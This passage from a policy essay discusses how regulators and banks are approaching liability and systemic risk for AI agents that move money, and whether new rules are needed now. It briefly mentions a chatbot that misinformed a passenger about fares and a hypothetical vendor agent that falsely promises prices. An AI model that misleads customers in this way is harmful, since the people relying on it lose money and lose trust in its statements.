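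Work on customers' agents is at an earlier stage:

- On 2 September, members of the US House Financial Services Committee questioned Heath Tarbert of Circle about settlement by smart contract and about identity checks when software starts a payment, as described in PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). A hearing creates no obligations.
- Later that month, the Bundesbank listed unclear liability among the risks of agentic payments and called for clear rules on decisions that software makes by probability. Its article is analysis and doesn't bind banks.
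- In October, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced plans for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). This could lead to binding rules, but a plan is not yet one.

In a speech describing the problem, Waller pointed out that payment firms used to ask whether a buyer was authorized to pay, and now also have to establish whether an agent may pay for that buyer.

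Banks are already setting liability policies for AI agents. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining these policies and whether they treat others unfairly. US banks have limited room to shift liability to customers, because consumers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a transfer counts as unauthorized, the bank's terms can't make the customer pay for it. But the bank may still argue that the customer authorized everything the agent did.

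### Can rules for single firms contain risks between firms?

Suppose ten payment firms each send 100 requests a second to the same model provider. All ten have arranged to use the same backup provider, which has spare capacity for 300 requests a second. A supervisor who tests any one firm will find that its backup works. But if the main provider fails, all ten firms will send the backup a total of 1,000 requests a second, and most of their agents will stop even though every firm has followed the rule.

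A firm can control its own agents, but it often can't see the facts that determine the risk to the market:

| How a failure spreads | What a firm can do | What it can't see | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents make the same mistake | Test its model | How many other firms rely on that model | A supervisor that collects data on model use |
| An error travels along a chain | Check what it buys | Whether its suppliers copied from one source | Standard-setters that require a record of origin |
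| Agents react to one another | Slow its own agents | How other firms' agents will respond | Market operators with circuit breakers |
| A shared service fails | Arrange a backup | Whether the backup has room for everyone | A supervisor of critical suppliers |

According to Hadfield and Koh, agents' buying mistakes don't distort market prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. Testing one agent can show how often it errs, but not whether its errors are independent of other agents' errors.

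Firm-level rules still reduce the risk between firms. If each firm's agents fail less often, fewer cascades start, and spending limits make each failure smaller. The FSB's practice on outside suppliers mentions concentration in the supply chain, but a firm that learns its provider serves the whole market has little reason of its own to switch.

The EU has one binding law that addresses system-wide risk, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It lets European supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical to finance and oversee them directly. The law starts from the suppliers that banks and other financial firms depend on, so a facilitator that serves thousands of small data vendors could be vital to the agents' market and still fall outside it.

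A supervisor could begin with a joint exercise, giving many firms the same false headline or outage on one morning, recording what their agents try to buy and sell, and adding up the orders. This would measure some of the reactions that no firm can observe alone. It would also cost less than imposing a mix of models on the market, and would show whether such a mix is needed.

### Are new rules needed now?

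The argument for waiting has merit because the market is small and existing law already assigns many of the losses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Courts can treat a vendor's selling agent the same way. If the data vendor's agent falsely promises measured prices, the consultancy has a claim under ordinary contract law, although a five-cent loss is too small to sue over.

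Detailed rules can also become outdated quickly or favour large firms. A compliance programme that costs $200,000 a year takes 20% of the revenue of a firm with sales of $1 million, but 0.02% of the revenue of one with sales of $1 billion. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its practices proportionate and neutral between technologies. It also warned against turning those practices or their case studies into prescriptive requirements, and welcomed the FSB's recognition that not adopting AI can create risks too. The GFMA's members would bear the cost of stricter rules, so the warning is partly self-interested. But the association did not ask for rules that might keep its members' smaller rivals out.

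Waiting can entrench large firms as well. Major US banks have begun to detect and delete outside agents that act in customers' accounts without authorization, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). This protects customers from hijacked agents, but without a rule on which agents a bank must accept, a bank could also block outside agents to favour its own. Similarly, Waller said that technical standards that work across platforms could help smaller merchants and payment firms compete.

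The gaps in existing law are specific enough to fix without a general law on AI agents. Legislators or regulators could state when an agent's payment counts as authorized and who must prove what the customer asked for. They could also make an operator liable when its agent ignores a recorded instruction. Such rules would cost honest firms little and spare small firms the expense of settling these questions in court. Licensing every agent would cost far more, and there is little evidence yet that it would prevent much harm.

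Registration and compulsory insurance fall in between. A law could exempt owners whose agents can spend less than, say, $10,000 a month, which would leave out the consultancy and nearly every buyer of five-cent files. Like a spending limit, the threshold would have to apply to an owner's agents combined. It should also account for what agents can do besides spending, because an agent that sells medical or financial data may handle only small payments and still cause large losses when the data are wrong.
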